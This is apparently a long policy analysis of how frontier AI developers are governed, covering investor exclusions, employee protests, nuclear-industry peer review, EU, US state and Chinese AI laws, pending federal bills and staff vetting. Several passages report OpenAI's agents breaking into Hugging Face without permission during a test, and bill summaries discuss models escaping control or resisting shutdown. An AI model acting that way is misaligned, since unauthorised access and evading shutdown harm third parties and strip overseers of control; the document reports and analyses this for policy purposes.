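Stoltenberg also wanted to reconsider the ban on investing in weapons makers. In The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025), he called it a paradox that Norway could order £10 billion of warships from BAE Systems but not own BAE shares, and pointed out that NATO's nuclear weapons protect Norway. ICAN replied that a customer pays for one product, while a shareholder profits from everything the company does. That is a fair answer on the warships but a less convincing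 one on NATO, because a country that relies on allied nuclear weapons needs somebody to build them. ICAN argues that nuclear deterrence is itself wrong, but few NATO governments accept this.

On 15 October 2026 a Norwegian government commission recommended lifting the ban for companies from nuclear-armed NATO allies (the United States, Britain and France). The fund could then invest tens of billions of dollars in companies such as Airbus, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, according to *Norwegen erwägt Ende des Investment-Banns für Rüstungskonzerne* (Fouche and Wagner, 2026). The Indian company Larsen & Toubro, which helps to build nuclear submarines, would presumably stay on the list. The government expects to make its own proposals in spring 2027, and observers consider parliament's approval certain.

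### Does it hurt a company when investors sell?

When a fund sells its shares in a company, another investor buys them, so the company doesn't directly gain or lose money. Exclusion can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price. The company then has to offer new investors a higher return, and this higher cost of capital makes some projects unprofitable.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large this effect should be. It depends on how much money belongs to investors who refuse to hold the shares, how many companies they shun, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. That correlation is very high, so other investors will switch to the shunned shares after a tiny fall in price. With less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth following such rules, they estimate that the cost of capital rises by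 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On $1 billion of new capital, that is $44,000 a year. They estimate that investors with more than 80 percent of the market would have to join in to make a real difference.

Evidence from studies of Norway's fund is more mixed. In *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) found that shares in excluded companies returned about 5 percent a year more than standard models would predict. That would be a heavy cost for a company raising money. But they could not connect the extra return to the fund's own decisions, since prices dipped when the fund sold shares or announced an exclusion and then recovered. Only 14 percent of the exclusions had ended because the company changed its business. If exclusion cost companies 5 percent a year, more of them would presumably have tried to get off the list.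 The extra return may instead reflect other risks that these companies share, such as future lawsuits or regulation.

Atta-Darkua (2017), in *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value*, also found a temporary effect. The average company lost $65 million in value around the announcement and recovered within two weeks. But Al Ayoubi and Enjolras (2021), in *How Norway's sovereign wealth fund negative screening affects firms' value and behaviour*, looked at 149 exclusions and found permanent losses for companies excluded for violating ethical norms. There may be some lasting harm, then, but most of this evidence suggests the harm is small. That harm matters even less to a contractor at a government-owned weapons plant, because the government pays for the buildings and equipment.

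Losing a customer is more serious for a company than being excluded by investors. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, was on many investors' exclusion lists for years but kept making the bombs until 2016, when orders had fallen and the US government had become reluctant to approve exports.

Frontier AI developers constantly need new money for computers, but if they look profitable, other investors will replace any who refuse to provide it. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore recommend that concerned investors buy shares and vote. This would not work at Meta or Google, where the founders' special shares give them a majority of the votes.

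### What the staff can stop

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. When the staff found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter demanding that Google withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

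Fewer than one in 20 of Google's staff protested, but they included people whom Google could not easily replace. The contract was also tiny for a company of Google's size, so Google lost little money by giving it up. The Pentagon found other suppliers, including Palantir, and Maven grew into one of its main AI programmes.

In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons. Demis Hassabis and a colleague said that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google did not face another staff revolt as large as the one in 2018. In 2024 it had fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, and several rounds of layoffs had probably made other employees more careful. A company can withdraw a promise it made to calm its staff once the staff have less power.

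Employees do not always want more caution, either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within five days. Many of them believed in him, but they also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his departure had put at risk.

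Staff and customers reacted when the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic in early 2026 for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to hold the same limits. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Anthropic's Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store. Within days, OpenAI amended its agreement to include wording against spying on Americans.

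This was much faster than the GE boycott, because a person can change chatbots in a minute, while a hospital buys a scanner once in many years. But the company loses almost nothing when a non-paying user leaves. Businesses with large contracts matter more, and they also care about price and quality. The episode made OpenAI revise a contract that people had read about in the news. It would be much harder to organise a boycott over a skipped safety test that nobody outside the company knows about.

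### The nuclear operators inspect each other

Competitors have the technical knowledge that customers and investors lack. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear power companies realised that one careless owner could ruin them all. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined.

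*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews plants. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and employees of rival plants for about two weeks. They watch operators at work, look at maintenance and training, and compare the plant with the best practice they have seen elsewhere. The visitors also take ideas back to their own plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mainly checks whether a plant meets the legal minimum, while INPO aims for excellence at every plant.

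INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it shows each plant's grade to the heads of all the companies at a private annual meeting. Rees thought this was the most powerful part of the system. A chief executive who knew little about reactors could see immediately that his plant was near the bottom, and so could the other chief executives.

The grades also affect the cost of insurance. After Three Mile Island, the companies created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their plants. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. No law requires a company to join INPO, but it would be very hard to run a reactor without this insurance.

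Peer pressure does not work on every company. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. In January 1988 INPO sent the company's board an unusually blunt letter calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's chief executive soon retired. Rees concluded that INPO needed the NRC behind it, because a company could ignore its competitors but not an order to shut down.

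INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a large hole in the reactor's steel lid that neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed. Leaking acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

The public cannot judge how often this happens, because INPO's reports are confidential. A consumer group sued the NRC for copies, and in 1992 a federal appeals court decided that the NRC could keep them secret. The court reasoned that companies would be less willing to hand over such information if anyone could read it. Managers probably speak more honestly in private, but people who live near a badly graded plant have at least as much reason to know the grade as a chief executive in another state.

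### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American power reactors have become much more reliable since 1980, and none has had another meltdown. The average reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. In 1980 reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. That figure rose to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and it has been above 90 percent in most years since.

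But it is very hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every company joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, especially on training and control rooms. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants.

Financial incentives mattered too. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners could no longer pass the cost of a badly run plant on to their customers, and a few large companies bought many of the reactors. In a 2012 study, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attributed a 10 percent increase in operating performance to these changes. The changes came too late to explain the fall in shutdowns during the 1980s, when INPO was new and most owners still had local monopolies. INPO therefore probably deserves a good part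 of the credit for the improvement in the 1980s, but less for later gains.

### Could AI companies do the same?

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks AI companies should try creating a similar body. In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, he divided regulation into two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and how to avoid them, and the second is to impose binding rules and penalties. INPO does the first, and he thinks an AI version should too. He would start with the big companies working in the United States, because a few of them control most of the frontier, and add others later.

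Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share research and information about threats and weaknesses in their models. However, the Forum does not inspect members' laboratories or grade members in front of each other, the practices that gave INPO its influence.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026 come closer to inspection, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. An evaluator who works inside the company every day could notice things that an inspector would miss on a two-week visit. Victor welcomes the idea but says it lacks the necessary independence. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. INPO chooses its own inspectors, and a plant manager who dislikes their report cannot send them away.

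Staffing would be harder than in the nuclear industry. The power companies of 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could learn everything about a plant in Georgia without its owner losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to beat it. Victor accepts that few companies would lend their best people or expose their secrets, and suggests hiring engineers who care about safety and paying them well. That is sensible, but the engineers' knowledge would quickly go out of date unless they kept returning to the companies, because the field changes every few months. Each company would then have to readmit engineers who knew its rivals' secrets.

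Akhil Bhardwaj, a business professor writing in Live Science, suggests that developers test each other's models before release and agree on abilities that no model should have. He acknowledges that the companies could act as a cartel, using safety as an excuse to hold back smaller rivals. American competition law could also be a problem, because an agreement among AI companies to delay their models would restrict what they sell, whereas INPO never told its members to build fewer reactors or sell less electricity. The AI companies would probably want the government's permission before making such an agreement.

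Companies in other industries regulate themselves partly because they expect the government to impose something worse if they don't. Victor's most important warning is that Washington probably can't make that threat credibly anymore, whoever is president. He also thinks no AI accident so far has been serious enough to frighten AI companies into action, the way Three Mile Island frightened nuclear companies. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it.

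He may be slightly too pessimistic about the government's power, since the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June 2026. But the owners of Peach Bottom could have known that letting operators sleep on duty might close their plant, whereas Anthropic had no comparable rule and had to negotiate. The threat of a suspension like Anthropic's gives a developer a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, but much less reason to let a competitor's engineers inspect its work.

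## What does the law require of frontier AI developers now?

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model. California, New York and Illinois have laws on safety plans and incident reports, and the federal government relies on voluntary measures. The European Union imposes heavier duties and can order a model off the market. China comes closest to requiring a licence for release, because a chatbot there must normally pass a government check before the public can use it.

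| Law | Who is covered | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
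| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China, whatever the model's size | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | August 2023 |

### The European Union can recall a model

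The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

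The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet the duties. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

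The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If its tests raise a serious and well-founded concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with annual sales of €400 billion that ignored such a demand could be fined €12 billion.

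But the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission before releasing a model. A recall also can't retrieve copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

### Three American states ask for plans and reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a computing threshold ten times as high as the European law's. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they measure and address catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

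Each developer sets its own danger thresholds. The state can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, since even the lowest-earning company in the top group earns that much in about 17 hours.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or is hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a federal draft of June 2026 that did not require actual harm. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Another category covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes tests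 designed to provoke such behaviour, so lawyers could argue about whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

Two other California bills deal with the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

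New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the fines, brought the Act close to California's law and removed the ban, which would have set a legal standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

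Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further than the other two states' laws on outside checks by requiring independent audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, groups the three laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The Trump administration wants Congress to override most state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on such laws, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it found onerous (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

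The White House has intervened in individual states too. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, a bill on safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it but then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican author later beat a sitting state senator in a primary. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois will stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

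### China checks a chatbot before launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot. The company tests its model, sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and waits for the central office's approval before launching. Several hundred services have registered.

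Under the official technical guidance, companies need a test bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It must also answer at least 95 percent of a set of harmless questions, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

Most of the listed dangers are things like subverting state power, discrimination and infringing other people's rights. A company may therefore spend months making sure its chatbot gives acceptable answers about Chinese politics, without anyone checking whether it could help build a biological weapon. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a very dangerous model and using it internally.

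Even so, China's system shows that a government can require approval before release without stopping the industry. Chinese companies have launched competitive models under it for three years. It is weaker evidence of whether officials could run a difficult safety test quickly, since checking answers to 2,000 questions is far easier than finding out whether a model would try to escape its developer's control.

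### Voluntary reviews and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that established federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call describes the reviews as voluntary, so a developer that declines one breaks no law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis.

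Developers may be less free than they appear. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If this is right, American developers already need something close to a licence, though no statute sets out its terms.

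The White House Accord of 29 September is the other main federal measure. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, lists four commitments:

- strong internal controls to monitor what the company's AI can do
- an internal team to run those controls
- cooperation with independent outside auditors
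- an independent committee to oversee the team

For two months the Accord had no public timetable. On 3 December officials met the companies and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for its controls, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

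In October the administration created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A warning from the head of the intelligence agencies probably carries some weight with companies that want government contracts, but it doesn't create a legal duty.

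Supporters of binding rules object that the companies are still policing themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord, showed why Congress had to pass laws.

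The Accord has the advantage of speed. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors by New Year's Day, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. But an auditor the developer can dismiss is no more independent than an embedded evaluator, and will work to standards the developer wrote.

### Who could stop a model?

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). More have appeared since. The bills differ most in who could stop a model and what that person would have to find first.

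| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what finding | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced, since revised |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three causes | Private draft |
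| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government, with its exact powers undecided | The model is unsafe | Under negotiation in September |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The model has not earned approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | The model is unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A serious incident has already happened | Introduced |
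| National AI Charter Act | Federal officials, by refusing approval or ordering a shutdown | The developer has not shown that a high-risk system is safe | Outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | The model counts as superintelligence | Introduced |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill sets three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports and notify the government of critical incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending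 over the same period, must also give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to its records.

The verification organisation asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would probably add $300 billion to the economy but has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model would pass if the organisation simply compared the two amounts. Many people would not accept that bet, especially if the developer's customers got the benefits and everyone else suffered the disaster.

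If the organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The process would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
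2. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the order in the federal court in Washington.

An order can cover training and internal use as well as public release. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

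This would be much better than how the Commerce Department treated Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, say what would end the order, send Congress a copy within three days and publish any final order, with redactions where necessary. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, so the government could not use export controls for that purpose.

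The wording has two problems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could mean either that the risk exists today or that the disaster is close. A developer would argue for the second meaning. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing and money but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the company could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring it back in.

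In a statement on Capitol Releases, Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, although she still wanted changes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for being very pessimistic about controlling AI, called it a "positive step" in the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters welcomed uniform rules instead of a patchwork of fifty state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, described the bill as mainly intended to make developers' work visible, but with "a big stick attached".

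The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was much less satisfied, objecting that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. The bill would also have immediately cancelled state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, while the market for verification organisations might take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could have had fewer obligations than before.

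Trahan's November revision answers the second objection. It would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revision would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. But Obernolte has not signed on. He had wanted national rules partly to avoid the patchwork of state laws, so Trahan may have improved the bill but lost the Republican who could get others to vote for it. Hashim and colleagues note that the revision still has no binding federal safety standards.

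### Anthropic asks for a judge

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a bill that Anthropic has written and shared with members of Congress. Like the framework that Anthropic published in June, the bill is aimed at developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

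To stop the model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

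Anthropic defended these as "sensible policies" that it had been recommending since June. A judge protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, and Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about that after its year of disputes with the government. But going through a judge also causes delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would stop the model first and defend the decision later, whereas here the model could keep running during the legal dispute.

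Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* called the approach lax and pointed out that developers might pay their own evaluators. That is a fair concern, though the FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay their auditors. The high thresholds are less of a weakness than the headline suggests, because they refer to the risk of harm, so a judge can act before anyone dies. But Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on that scale, so the department would have to convince a judge of the risk without a known precedent.

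The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under it, Anthropic would face stricter federal rules and fewer state ones.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the closest of the introduced bills to a nuclear licence. The regulator would rely on testing by independent verification organisations.

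The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer sees it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the current bills and think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once.

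Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a less specific approach, a duty of care that would oblige developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block unsafe models, and that developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The report relied on unnamed sources, and no text had been published as of September.

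Cruz has said the work is about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run those tests. A duty of care can adapt to new dangers better than a list can, but a developer would not know exactly what it required until a court ruled on it. The draft would also override state laws, which would bring back the objection that made Trahan rewrite her bill.

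Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate and to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could trigger a shutdown directly. Executives would have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

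Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the idea because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators also must meet public conditions before doing business. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor without a vote in Congress. Under Jayapal's plan, politicians would vote on individual companies, giving those companies a strong reason to spend money on elections. Her outline also leaves "AI company" undefined. Google could not easily meet the ownership rules, because it trains models, runs data centres and owns a search engine.

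### Shutdowns and bans

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems. Their bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order would carry fines of up to $20 million a day.

Rep. Ted Lieu and Moran introduced the AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

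Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities in the bill's definition include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to switch the system off.

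Supporters of a ban can quote industry leaders such as Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of disaster. Trump, however, has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and regards AI as essential to competition with other countries.

Defining which models the ban covers is a more practical difficulty. AI systems already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission. If a few such abilities were enough, the ban could apply to models companies have already built. If a model had to have every listed ability, a developer could dispute whether it had the last one while the model did harm with the others.

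### What Congress could pass

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, by Lau and colleagues' count. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to vote with them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

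Members of both parties are concerned about AI. More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. In an exit poll, more than half the voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the new Congress meets. Any of the bills that have not passed by 3 January will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

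## How do AI developers vet staff, guard models and choose customers?

No general American law requires the people who train frontier AI models to hold a security clearance or pass a government check. Developers mostly decide whom to hire, how well to protect a model's weights and who may use it. The main legal limits are the rules on classified work, sanctions and exports. In 2026 the Commerce Department showed that the export rules can suddenly affect an AI company.

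### Background checks and their legal limits

Google and OpenAI began screening job applicants and employees more closely in 2024 because they feared Chinese espionage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. In one OpenAI training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports.

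Wilkins' *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that in 2025 OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners and cut the number of people who could learn about sensitive projects. It may have needed to do much more. Five unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 one of its executives reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

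Two months later, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recordings, not with stealing secrets or working for a foreign government. A check at hiring would probably not have prevented the alleged misconduct, because it came after he had the job.

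Employment law limits how far an AI developer can copy the vetting at a nuclear weapons plant, where a psychologist assesses workers every year. Federal disability law lets an employer require a medical examination of current staff only if the job makes it necessary, which would be hard to argue for most programmers. In California, an employer may not ask about criminal convictions until it has made a conditional job offer.

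California also requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant to disclose what the inquiry covers, get the applicant's written permission and offer a copy of the report. That is reasonable for an ordinary job, but it would tell a suspected spy what the investigators know. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies help with vetting, which they may decline.

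Vetting foreign staff is harder. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, though many may since have become citizens. Federal law forbids employers to turn away refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship, unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after it made permanent residents show foreign passports as part of its export checks.

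Yet export law sometimes requires a company to treat foreigners differently, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export, as it does for nuclear engineers. AI models complicate this because they can produce controlled information on request. If a Chinese researcher tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon, the model's answer may be an illegal export. Just Security recommends recording staff's prompts to internal models and the answers, and keeping some foreign employees out of tests of whether models can help design weapons.

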